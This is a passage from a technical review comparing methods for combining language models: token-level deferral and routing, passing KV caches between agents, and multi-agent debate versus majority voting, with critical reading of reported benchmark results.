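The gain on GSM8K is less certain because Shen and colleagues tested only 200 of its problems, compared with a 750-problem subset of MATH. The increase from 34.5% to 43.5% on GSM8K means 87 correct answers instead of 69. Proxy tuning, which adds the effect of tuning a small model to a large one's logits, solved 117 of the GSM8K problems when all its models had the same mathematical training. It did worse than the small model alone when its two small models came from the general Llama family. Co-LLM had the advantage of being able to combine models with different training. When both models were ordinary Llama models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, proxy tuning scored higher than Co-LLM on all four of the paper's test sets.

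Shen and colleagues also replaced the trained deferral head with simpler rules on that Llama pair. Choosing a model at random for each token cut the GSM8K score to 17.0%. Running both models and keeping the more confident one's token gave 38.0%, compared with 45.0% for Co-LLM. A version whose deferral labels stayed fixed throughout training scored 40.0%, which they take as evidence for letting the labels change. But the threshold they selected for that version on GSM8K was 1.00, so the assistant never wrote a token. Two ways of training the same 7B model thus differed by 5.5 points without any collaboration, so differences of this size are weak evidence about deferral.

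These results are now dated. In experiments from August 2026, Qwen3-1.7B, which is a quarter the size of Co-LLM's base model, solved 82.0% of GSM8K on its own.

### What deferral saves

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the large model, called the assistant, writes 20% of them. Co-LLM calls the large model 40 times and the small one 200 times, since the deferral head needs the small model's hidden state at every token. Proxy tuning calls the large model 200 times and small models 400 times. At the rates Shen and colleagues measured with the 34B assistant, Co-LLM would call the large model 60 times for a 200-token answer on GSM8K and 160 times on MATH, where the assistant wrote most of the text.

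The number of calls is a better guide to waiting time than to total computation, because the assistant still has to process the tokens the base model wrote. Some deferrals are unnecessary, because both models would have written the same token.

Another drawback of deferring completely at a given token is that Co-LLM doesn't check the assistant's token or take it back. Shen and colleagues show a recipe in which one bad token from the assistant led to an endless list of chopped herbs.

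### Switching models for facts

The two models can be the same size and cover the same subjects. Developers pretrain a model on a large body of text, then align it by tuning it to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*, started from the observation that alignment can make a model worse at recalling facts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B answered 91.4% correctly with greedy search. The aligned version answered 83.3% correctly with greedy search and 82.5% with sampling.

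The system alternates between the aligned and pretrained versions of the model. The aligned model proposes a token, and a classifier predicts whether it is critical, meaning that it belongs to a name, date, number or other fact that must not vary at random. If it is critical, the program discards the proposal and the pretrained model writes the token by greedy search. Otherwise, the program keeps the proposal. The pretrained model's prompt includes a few sample questions and answers so that it continues in the form of an answer.

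To train the classifier, Jin and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write questions about Wikipedia articles, answer them and extract the critical words from its answers. They didn't check whether the answers were right, because a wrong date appears in the same place in a sentence as the right one would. The classifier's predictions matched these labels on 83% of tokens.

With the 70B models, this raised the aligned model's score under sampling from 82.5% to 88.0% on TriviaQA and from 46.4% to 51.9% on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. A simpler rule that switched models wherever the aligned model was uncertain reached 85.5% on TriviaQA, less than the trained classifier. Averaging the two models' probabilities at the critical tokens gave 86.7%, slightly less than switching models completely at those tokens.

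In five of eight comparisons, though, the pretrained model alone scored even higher, so the method is useful only to someone who wants the aligned model's style as well as the facts. The scoring also counted an answer as correct if the expected words appeared anywhere in it. The classifier is a separate model with 13 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of the smallest models it was used with, whereas Co-LLM's deferral head is a single layer.

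### When no expert has the right token

Co-LLM and the critical-token method can only choose between the tokens that their models offer. If all of them favor a wrong token, the router has no good choice. FusionRoute, published in 2026, deals with this by making the router a language model in its own right. At each token, it selects one of several specialized models, the experts, and adds its own logits to the selected expert's:

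$$\log P(x) = \log p_{\text{router}}(x) + \log p_{\text{expert}}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the chosen expert gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the router gives them (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Multiplying the two probabilities for each token, as in proxy tuning, gives 0.10, 0.28 and 0.01, which normalize to about (0.26, 0.72, 0.03), so the second token becomes more likely than the first. If the router gave all three tokens equal probability, the expert's distribution would not change.

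Training has two phases. In the first, the router learns to predict correct answers and to favor the expert whose predictions fit them. It learns which expert to favor only from tokens on which the experts disagree, because all of them predict punctuation and common words about equally well. In the second phase, the router learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same question. The objective rewards the combined system for favoring the better answer and treats the expert's contribution as fixed. When the expert already strongly favors that answer, the router has little to correct, so its weights barely change. The preference pairs don't affect the layer that selects experts, because they tended to make its choices worse.

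*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* tests this with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, specialized in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The baselines include a single 8B model fine-tuned on the same data and Collab, an earlier method that scores each expert's proposed token with a separate reward model. The paper averages results across five benchmarks.

| System | Average score (%) |
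|---|---|
| Best single expert (instructions) | 51.2 |
| Collab | 50.2 |
| Single fine-tuned model | 53.6 |
| FusionRoute without the router's logits | 52.2 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 |

FusionRoute had the best average among the systems tested, and did again with a family of smaller Gemma 2 models. The paper reports that the mathematics expert scored 86% on GSM8K and FusionRoute 82%, which contradicts its claim that FusionRoute matches or exceeds the experts in their own subjects. A much simpler router that recognized each benchmark and sent every question to the best expert for it would have averaged 58.2%, more than FusionRoute. Telling mathematics from programming is not hard, so these benchmarks give little reason to switch models in the middle of an answer. FusionRoute also runs two 8B models for every token, the router and an expert, while the fine-tuned model runs alone.

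Removing the router's logits lowered performance by 4.4 points, but the reduced version also skipped the second training phase, so it was trained on less data. The comparison can't separate the benefit of the added logits from that of the extra training, so it isn't direct evidence that the router needs to do more than choose an expert.

### Does the theory rule out pure selection?

The paper also proves that a router that only selects experts cannot be sure of finding a nearly perfect answer, even if some sequence of experts would produce one. The proof uses an artificial task in which each token in the first half of the answer earns a reward of about 1. In the second half, the reward almost vanishes unless the router happened to choose one secret sequence of experts in the first half.

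The router's only guidance is how much reward an ideal writer could still collect from each point. This gives no information about the secret sequence, because the ideal writer isn't restricted to the experts' tokens and can always leave their paths to collect the full reward. With three experts and an answer of 20 tokens, the router has to guess the first half from $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sequences, and a wrong guess leaves it with about half the possible reward.

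The theorem is sound as a worst case, and it identifies a real weakness in training a router by imitation. Correct answers show what an ideal writer would do next, but not whether the experts can finish what they have started. The theorem doesn't show that this failure is common in real text, where a good beginning usually makes a good ending easier. It also doesn't cover a router that learns from whether its own answers succeed, because that router receives information the theorem assumes it lacks.

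The guarantee for FusionRoute rests on a stronger assumption, that the combined distribution is already close to the ideal writer's. Training is supposed to achieve this. The paper also proves a similar guarantee for pure selection if at every point some expert is nearly ideal. The theorem therefore compares pure selection under weak assumptions with FusionRoute under strong ones. Even without the theorem, there is a simpler argument that a router with its own logits can produce a token that none of the experts would have picked. It can do this because it is a full language model, and its corrections are only as good as that model.

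### Ranking the small model's own candidates

FusionRoute adds tokens to the experts' choices. In *Select to Think*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a small model needs a large one to supply tokens at all. They examined the 1% of positions where the distributions of a 1.5B and a 32B Qwen2.5 model differed most. The large model's preferred token was the small model's first choice only 30% of the time, but it was among eight candidates from the small model 95% of the time. For a 0.5B model, the second figure was still 83%.

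In their method, S2T, the small model therefore proposes eight candidates at such positions, and the program picks the one to which the large model gives the highest probability. In a control version called Takeover, the large model writes the token freely at the same positions. Restricting the large model to the small model's candidates did not lower the average score on four mathematics benchmarks. The 1.5B model scored 36.9% alone, 55.8% with S2T and 55.7% with Takeover.

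S2T was also slower than the 32B model alone, taking 40.5 seconds per MATH problem compared with 31.9. It finds the positions where the models differ most by comparing their next-token distributions, so it has to run the large model at every position.

For practical use, Ye and colleagues propose S2T-Local, which trains the small model to rank candidate tokens as the large model would, so that the system can answer questions without the large model. The small model processes each candidate as if it had already written it and outputs a score through a few vocabulary entries that normal text never uses. A second trained component predicts when to use this scoring. The small model's scores picked the large model's top choice from eight candidates about two thirds of the time, compared with one eighth for random guessing.

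S2T-Local raised the 1.5B model's mathematics average from 36.9% to 45.8% and increased the time per MATH problem from 9.3 to 10.2 seconds. A majority vote over eight separate answers, which needs about eight times the computation, gave 43.7%. Although Ye and colleagues trained the ranking only on mathematics, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.7% to 56.9%. S2T-Local's mathematics average is about ten points lower than that of the version with the large model present.

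### Choosing a token the small model can use

S2T counts a choice as an error when it differs from the large model's. But the large model's top-ranked token may begin a step that only a large model can complete, such as jumping straight to a simplified equation when the small model needs to write out the intermediate line. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks candidates by how well the small model can continue from them.

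The direct way to measure this would be to let the small model finish the answer from every candidate, which is too slow. FutureBridge uses a cheaper substitute during training:

1. The small model works on a problem until it reaches a position where its next-token distribution is unusually spread out.
2. Both models contribute their eight most probable tokens to a common pool.
3. The large model completes the solution from that position, and the program keeps the completion only if its final answer is correct.
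4. The program puts each candidate in turn in front of this same completion and measures how probable the small model finds the tokens that follow.

The score of a candidate $c$ is the average over the next $H$ tokens of the completion, $f_1, \dots, f_H$:

$$B(c) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p_{\text{small}}(f_h \mid \text{prefix}, c, f_1, \dots, f_{h-1})$$

Li and colleagues settled on 64 tokens. Since the completion is the same for every candidate, any difference in score comes from the candidate. They then trained an add-on to the small model to predict these scores from the prefix and the candidate alone, so the system needs no completion when it answers a new question. The large model only lists its top eight tokens at uncertain positions, at most eight times per problem. The add-on then picks one token from the pool.

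With Qwen3-1.7B as the small model and Qwen3-32B as the large one, FutureBridge raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 50.4%, using 4.8 large-model calls per problem. S2T reached 49.1% with the same number of calls. Both took a little over three times as long as the small model alone. A baseline in which the large model writes the rest of the answer from the first uncertain position scored 48.4%. Li and colleagues call this baseline "Takeover", a name Ye and colleagues use for a different baseline.

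The lead over S2T is small, at 1.1 points on each of the two sets of problems from AIME, an American school competition. That is one more solved problem in 90 attempts if the figures average three runs over 30 problems. With the 0.6B model, the lead was much larger, at 43.6% to 36.5%, which fits the idea that a weaker model has more trouble following a strong one's preferences. But the score on MATH-500 rose from 33.5% to 74.8%, which is a remarkable gain from a handful of single tokens and needs independent replication.

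The paper's tests of its separate parts, all with the 1.7B model, give a mixed picture.

| Source of the candidates | Ranked by | Mathematics average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Large model's probabilities (S2T) | 49.1 |
| Both models | Large model's probabilities | 47.2 |
| Small model | FutureBridge | 47.9 |
| Large model | FutureBridge | 48.3 |
| Both models | FutureBridge | 50.4 |

When the system chose tokens by the large model's probabilities, adding that model's own candidates to the pool lowered the score by about two points. This supports the claim that some of the large model's top candidates don't suit the small model, although Ye and colleagues found no such loss with Takeover. When only the small model's candidates were available, choosing by the large model's probabilities gave a better result than FutureBridge's ranking. FutureBridge therefore shows that its measure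 makes better use of the larger pool, but not that it is better in general.

The measure is also inherently limited because it records how easily the small model follows a solution someone else has written, not whether it can find one. Li and colleagues checked this by letting the small model finish from individual candidates, and their ranking picked a successful candidate 6.5 to 6.9 percentage points more often than the large model's probabilities did. The method also requires a shared tokenizer and, for training, problems whose answers a program can verify, and it was tested only in mathematics.

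Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, a study of single models without an assistant. At 500 mostly very uncertain positions in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning, they took every token with a probability of at least 1% and let the model finish 128 times from each. The best and worst candidates at a position differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points in how often they led to a correct answer. The model's own next-token probabilities were barely better than guessing at identifying the better candidate, scoring 50.9% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity scored 58.7%.

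This confirms that a token's probability does not always match its usefulness, but Yang and colleagues did not test a large model's probabilities as a guide for a small one, as FutureBridge would require. Their results also suggest that a model can improve only modestly by selecting its own tokens better. Using the predictor to choose up to 64 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 50.2% to 54.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Picking at random among the same plausible tokens gave 51.8%. FutureBridge reported a gain of 13 points from fewer than five tokens per problem, though with different problems and much shorter answers. If both results hold up, most of FutureBridge's gain probably comes from the large model's knowledge of the problem.

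## Does passing internal states work better than passing text?

Token-level methods combine models within a single answer, whereas agents that work on a task in turn usually hand over by writing a message. Latent communication replaces that message with the sender's hidden states or KV cache, which is usually faster because the sender doesn't have to write anything out. It is much less certain that it also improves the answers. In August 2026, an audit of one well-known system found that on several standard benchmarks, the receiver did about as well with a cache from the wrong question as with one from the right question.

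### What text leaves out

A written message leaves out the alternatives to each token the model picked, as well as whatever the sender chose not to mention. An agent that summarizes 40,000 tokens in 300 must guess what the receiver will need.

A hidden state still reflects those alternatives and, according to Liu, which parts of the context mattered. A KV cache covers everything the sender read or wrote, so the sender doesn't have to guess what to include.

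If both agents run the same model, though, the receiver could compute everything in a document's cache by reading the document itself. Passing the cache then only saves time, unless the written message would have left something out or the sender did extra computation that it didn't write out.

### Five designs

CIPHER, from 2023, stays closest to ordinary text. As Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, describe it, the sender computes its next-token distribution as usual, but instead of picking a token it sends the average of the token embeddings $e_i$, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

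$$\bar{e} = \sum_i p_i \, e_i$$

In the medical example, this would be 0.60 times the embedding of "continue", plus 0.30 times that of "stop", plus 0.10 times that of "reduce". The receiver processes this vector as if it were a token. CIPHER preserves the sender's uncertainty, but the sender still has to produce its message one step at a time.

AC, from 2025, avoids those steps. It takes the hidden state of the sender's last token at one layer and puts it in place of the receiver's, or combines the two. Shi and colleagues found a weakness in this. In the later layers, the last token's hidden state carries most of what a model needs for its own answer, so overwriting it damages the receiver's grasp of the question. They tested AC on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents. With a pair of 3-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the hidden state lowered the score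 from 23 without any communication to 5. (The score, F1, measures the overlap in words with the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.)

KVComm, Shi and colleagues' own method, leaves the receiver's hidden states alone. The sender reads a document and passes on the keys and values from some of its layers. The receiver places them in front of its own keys and values at the same layers, and can then attend to the document's tokens. To choose the layers, the program measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the document in each layer $l$. It scales this to a score $A_l$ between 0 and 1 and combines it with a bell curve that favors layers near a chosen depth $\mu$:

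$$S_l = \alpha A_l + (1-\alpha)\exp\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The method selects the layers that score highest on a small calibration set, which can be a single example, and uses them for all later questions. Each layer has to represent information the same way in the sender and the receiver, so both must be the same model or fine-tuned versions of one base model.

*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes how Cache-to-Cache trains a translator between different models. Both models first read the same text. At each token and layer, a trained network uses the keys of both models to compute a correction to add to the receiver's keys. A second network does the same for the values, and learned gates switch the corrections off in layers where they don't help. Each pair of models needs its own translator.

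In LatentMAS, all agents run the same model and share a growing cache that serves as working memory. After an agent reads its input, the program feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as if it were the embedding of the next token, and repeats this for a set number of steps without generating text. Each step adds an entry to the cache. The agent then passes the whole cache, including everything it received from earlier agents, to the next one. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of this kind with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, in which only the solver writes text.

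| Design | What the sender passes | Which models can use it |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | One averaged embedding per step | Models that share an embedding table |
| AC | The last token's hidden state | Models with a similar architecture |
| KVComm | Keys and values from selected layers | Copies or fine-tuned versions of one base model |
| Cache-to-Cache | A cache, through a trained translator | Any pair with its own translator, if both read the same text |
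| LatentMAS | The full cache, including wordless steps | Copies of one model |

Researchers are still trying to loosen these restrictions. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a training-free method that averages two models' caches, but the caches must have the same number of layers and the same dimensions. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) proposes a trained translator that converts the sender's cache into one for a receiver from another model family, so the receiver doesn't have to read the text itself.

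### The size of a cache

Consider a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer and 128 numbers per head, each stored in 2 bytes. Every token has both a key and a value, so its share of the cache takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

A cache for 1,000 tokens is therefore about 131 megabytes. The same tokens sent as text need about 3 kilobytes, because a token's number in the vocabulary fits in three bytes. Sending the cache would take 3.5 seconds over a Wi-Fi link at 300 megabits per second, and 0.3 milliseconds between two processors in one server linked at 450 gigabytes per second. Passing full caches is practical within a data center but slow almost anywhere else.

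Even with faster links, the receiver needs room for the caches. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, had three agents read a total of 120,000 tokens and report to a fourth. For the model they used, Qwen 3 8B, the formula gives 147,456 bytes per token, or 17.7 GB for the three caches together. The caches also filled so much of the receiver's context window that it never had enough room to answer.

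### Sending less

Zhang and colleagues' method, KITE, passes on the keys and values of a single layer. To choose the layer, the program has the solver write an answer with the full cache and records its last-layer hidden states. It then feeds the same answer back to the solver with only one layer's cache at a time and measures how much the hidden states change. KITE then uses the layer that changes them least for all later tasks. This makes messages 28 to 36 times smaller, so 1,000 tokens in the example above would take about 4 MB.

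CacheBack, a method by Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, keeps only the tokens that matter for the receiver's question. After the sender reads its documents, CacheBack appends the question and measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to each earlier position. It gives extra weight to positions that matter strongly to only a few words of the question, because a plain average would rank them too low. The sender then passes on the highest-scoring positions, each as a single vector instead of keys and values for every layer. For Qwen 3 8B, this change in format alone makes the data for each position 18 times smaller.

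Latent Cache Flow compresses Cache-to-Cache's translator, or adapter, which the operator stores once, rather than the messages. The original adapter takes up 956 MB for two models with only 1.1 billion parameters between them. Rossi and colleagues reduced it to 13 MB by replacing its separate networks for keys and values with one narrow shared network and removing the layers that contributed little. In early experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter sender and a 0.6-billion-parameter receiver, the smaller adapter averaged 31.3% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 29.1% for Cache-to-Cache and 23.6% for the receiver alone. The researchers have applied for a patent on the method, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well with larger models.

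### Accuracy and speed compared with text

The table shows results for which the researchers also tested agents that exchange text.

| Method | Test | Score with text | Score with internal states | Speed relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVComm, 70% of layers | HotpotQA, two 3B Llama models | 43 | 65 | No figure |
| LatentMAS | Average over its benchmarks | Baseline | 2.8 to 4.6 points higher | 4.0 to 4.3 times as fast |
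| Latent Cache Flow | HotpotQA, two 0.6B Qwen models | 32.7 | 35.1 | 5.3 times as fast |
| CacheBack, a quarter of positions | FanOutQA, Qwen 3 8B | 40.7 | 55.3 | 3.2 times as fast |
| KITE | Seven benchmarks | Baseline | Comparable | No figure |

KVComm's 22-point lead over text owes much to a weak baseline. The sender had the document but not the question, so it had to write its message without knowing what the receiver would need. When Shi and colleagues put the document and the question into one prompt, the receiver scored 73, more than it did with the cache. Their own figures also don't support their claim that as few as 30% of the layers give results comparable to that single prompt. With 30%, the Llama pair dropped to 46, and a pair of Qwen models scored 2, when the receiver alone scored 13.

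Latent Cache Flow gave each of two models five of the ten paragraphs that come with a HotpotQA question. The sender passed on either a written message or a compressed summary of its cache. The abstract reports a 7.5% higher F1 score and 23% more exactly correct answers than with text, which are gains of 2.5 and 4.8 percentage points. The claimed 8.5-fold speed-up applies only to the first token of the answer. The researchers also trained the adapter on HotpotQA, whereas the text agents had no such training. A receiver that read all ten paragraphs scored only 30.0, less than with either kind of message. Missing evidence can't explain that low score, so part of the adapter's gain probably comes from learning how to answer this type of question.

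CacheBack's comparison is fairer because the text agents also saw the receiver's question before they wrote. FanOutQA's questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, such as the heights of the highest points in the five largest US states. Across four model families, CacheBack scored 7.3 to 20.7 points higher than text and was 1.3 to 8.0 times as fast. The content of the messages clearly mattered, since accuracy fell from 46% to 23% at one setting when Rossi and colleagues selected positions using an unrelated question instead of the receiver's.

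However, this may be an advantage of quoting over summarizing. Most of what CacheBack sends represents words in the source documents, and Rossi and colleagues note that sending the token numbers for those words would be enough. The message would then be mostly excerpts, which an agent could also have copied out as text. The test had only 50 questions, so each is worth two points, and the figures are for selected settings within each model family. The speed-up also depends on the workload. The researchers submitted all 50 tasks at once to eight processors, so agents that were slow to write also delayed other tasks.

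The results in *Agent Primitives* are more puzzling. Qwen3-8B answered 61.3% of questions about very long texts correctly with a cache and 51.6% with natural language. In another test, one copy of the model had to continue a mathematical solution that another copy had started. With 25 irrelevant sentences mixed in, it succeeded in 77% of cases with a cache and 40% with text. But the paper also assumes that a model responds to a cache much as it would to the text the cache was computed from. If so, gaps this large probably come from some other difference between the two set-ups.

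### Giving the receiver the wrong cache

A higher score with a cache doesn't show that the receiver used what was in it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this directly in LatentMAS. They left the receiver, its prompt and its settings alone and changed only the cache that reached it. The receiver got one of the following:

- the cache that the sender had made for the question at hand,
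- the cache that the sender had made for a different question in the same batch,
- a cache of the same shape filled with zeros,
- random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real cache.

The second condition is the most informative. It uses the same set of caches across a batch as the first condition, but pairs each one with the wrong question. If the receiver uses what the sender worked out about a particular question, the swap should lower its accuracy.

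In the first experiment, the receiver needed information from the sender to answer. The sender read four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up code word. The receiver saw one of the code words and had to pick the matching name from four options. With the sender's cache of those facts, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read facts irrelevant to the question, the receiver got 117 to 126 right, about the same as guessing. With a cache from another question, it got only 53 to 60 right, because in about 64% of cases it chose the option that would have been correct for the other question.

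This shows that a relayed cache can carry specific information and that the receiver reads it. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with five models from three families, and again when they wrote the facts as short paragraphs. These results don't show that a cache carries more than text, because Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly when the facts were in its prompt as text. Mistral-Nemo-12B got at least 499 out of 500 right from text, but only 420 to 431 with the cache.

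### Questions the receiver could answer alone

The second experiment used three standard benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The sender and receiver saw the same question. Each condition had 500 questions and five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for the cases where Cheng and colleagues also ran the receiver without a cache.

| Model and benchmark | No cache | Zeros | Another question's cache | Right cache |
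|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The receiver's accuracy was almost the same whether the cache came from the right question or a different one. The right cache's largest advantage was 1.5 points, for the 4B model on GSM8K, and even there the receiver did better with no cache. Replacing the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so the cache's contents did affect the receiver's answers.

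Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. They chose 2.8 points, the average gain over text that the LatentMAS paper reports for agents working in sequence. They ruled out a difference that large in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, two of which used a 14B model. For Mistral-Nemo, they found no benefit from the right cache but could not rule one out.

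Results on MedQA show that a cache can help without carrying any information about the question. Replacing the right cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points. The zeros themselves caused 3.7 points of that drop, since the receiver scored that much higher with no cache at all. Any properly formed cache, even one about a different patient, raised the score 10.6 points above having no cache, and the right cache added only 0.4 more.

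A large part of the 10.6-point gain, and possibly all of it, seems to come from the receiver giving more answers that the marking program could read. Without a cache, the program could not read 554 of 2,500 answers and counted them as wrong. With the right cache, it could not read 34. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right 82% of the time without a cache and 76% of the time with one. This doesn't prove that the cache made the receiver less accurate, because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

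Zhang and colleagues report that with KITE, sending one layer of the cache instead of all of them raised accuracy by up to 23.3 points. But a full cache lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 7 points on easy science questions, so some of KITE's improvement over full caches may come from removing a harmful message. That would fit with KITE doing only about as well as text.

### Harder problems and other systems

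Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a smaller audit of LatentMAS at about the same time, also by swapping messages between questions. On MATH-500, which is harder than GSM8K, the cache raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points over no message. A cache from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 came from content specific to the problem. With Qwen3-8B, the cache raised accuracy by 10 points, but only 1.9 of those depended on the cache coming from the right problem.

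The 6.7-point difference is the best evidence that LatentMAS can pass on useful work when both agents see the same question. But it comes from a single run on 60 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 12.5 points. On GSM8K, Zhang and Emu found a 5.2-point benefit from the right content with the 4B model, much more than Cheng and colleagues did. However, a message the receiver produced for itself with the same amount of computation did at least as well as the sender's, so the extra computation may have mattered more than the second agent.

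Cheng and colleagues also ran their test with invented facts on two other systems. When KVComm sent 11 of 36 layers, the receiver answered 153 to 165 of 500 questions correctly, compared with 111 to 117 when the cache came from another question. So some information got through, but only about a tenth as much as with LatentMAS's full cache. This fits KVComm's poor scores in its own paper when it sent 30% of the layers.

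Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts with Cache-to-Cache. The receiver got 114 to 117 questions right with the correct cache and 104 to 126 with a wrong one. This test is harsh because Cache-to-Cache was designed for two models that have read the same text. Cheng and colleagues also used a 7B sender and an 8B receiver, whereas most of the published Cache-to-Cache results are for a 0.6B receiver. They don't claim that the published gains are false.

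### Are the improvements consistent?

*KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting caches from tampering, refers to "consistent accuracy improvements over text-based pipelines" in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. The evidence for consistent improvement is thin. Cheng and colleagues tested seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark. LatentMAS's own published results for those seven range from 1.6 points worse than text to 2.3 points better, and three are worse.

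The audit doesn't show that LatentMAS's average gain over text is wrong, because it didn't test agents that exchange text. A cache with no useful information could still beat misleading text messages. The audit also left out the areas where LatentMAS reports its largest gains, such as 5.1 points on a set of programming problems that was too small for the test. But on the benchmarks it covered, the audit makes it very unlikely that the receiver gains much from the information about a question in the sender's internal states.

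The gains in speed are better supported, since they come from not writing text and don't depend on what the cache contains. *Agent Primitives* reports that its cache-based teams needed a third to a quarter of the time and tokens of text-based ones, but still 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as a single agent. If the receiver can answer the question alone, as it could on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, it is fastest to leave out the other agents. Cheng and colleagues recommend passing caches when the sender has information that the receiver lacks.

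Hybrid protocols use both internal states and text. Liu describes agents that use internal states for intermediate signals and text for final answers and justifications that people need to check. LatentMAS already works roughly like this, since only its last agent writes text. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which examines the effects of passing on a corrupted cache, describes hybrid protocols as a way to keep more control than a fully latent exchange allows. LatentMAS also has a debugging mode that generates text alongside the hidden steps so that developers can inspect them. But that text is a separate output of the sender, and it can't show what the receiver took from the cache.

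## Do models answer better after reading one another's drafts?

Any two models can exchange text. In the simplest method, each model reads the others' draft answers before giving its own final one. This usually produces better answers than asking one model once, but it takes several times as much computation. On most question sets, the same models do about as well when they answer separately and a program picks the most common answer.

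### Debate and layered drafts

The best-known protocol is multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out as follows:

1. Several copies of a model answer the question separately.
2. The program adds the other copies' answers to each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response.
3. The program repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds, by which time the copies usually agree.

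In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 gems and another gave the correct total, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 one round later.

Du and colleagues tested three copies of ChatGPT with two rounds of debate.

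| Method | Arithmetic (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One copy reviewing its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

On GSM8K, debate's lead over the vote is about as large as the margin of error on each score. The debate also generated at least twice as many answers as the vote counted. On MMLU, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, but that comparison didn't include a vote. The more interesting cases are those in which every copy started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one, because a vote over the first answers could not have produced it.

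Mixture-of-Agents (MoA) is a way to combine different models. It is based on the mixture-of-experts layers inside a single network, but uses complete models that exchange text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged the models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, each write an answer. The models in the next layer each receive the question and all of these answers, and are told to evaluate the answers critically and combine them into a better one. A single model in the last layer, called the aggregator, writes the final answer. The standard version has two layers of six open models each, plus the aggregator, so it needs 13 model calls per question.

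On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions typical of real use, MoA scored 65.1%, GPT-4o 57.5% and the best of the six models on its own 51.3%. The score estimates how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the system's answer to a reference answer, so it doesn't directly measure correctness.

### How much a vote can gain

Suppose five answers to a question with two options are independent, and each is right with a probability of 70%. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

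$$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

If five answers each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. Five copies of one answer are either all right or all wrong, so their vote is still right only 70% of the time.

Voting over repeated samples from one model usually helps less than this calculation suggests, because questions differ in difficulty. If the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, it still averages 70%, but a vote of five raises this only to 75%. If its chances are 100% and 40%, the vote lowers the average to 66%, since the majority is usually wrong on the hard half. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes if it is the most common.

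Debate makes the answers less independent. If five copies of a model have all adopted the same draft, counting their votes at the end adds nothing. Debate therefore has to improve the individual answers enough to make up for this loss.

### Debate compared with a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, using five copies of a model on seven question sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

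| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
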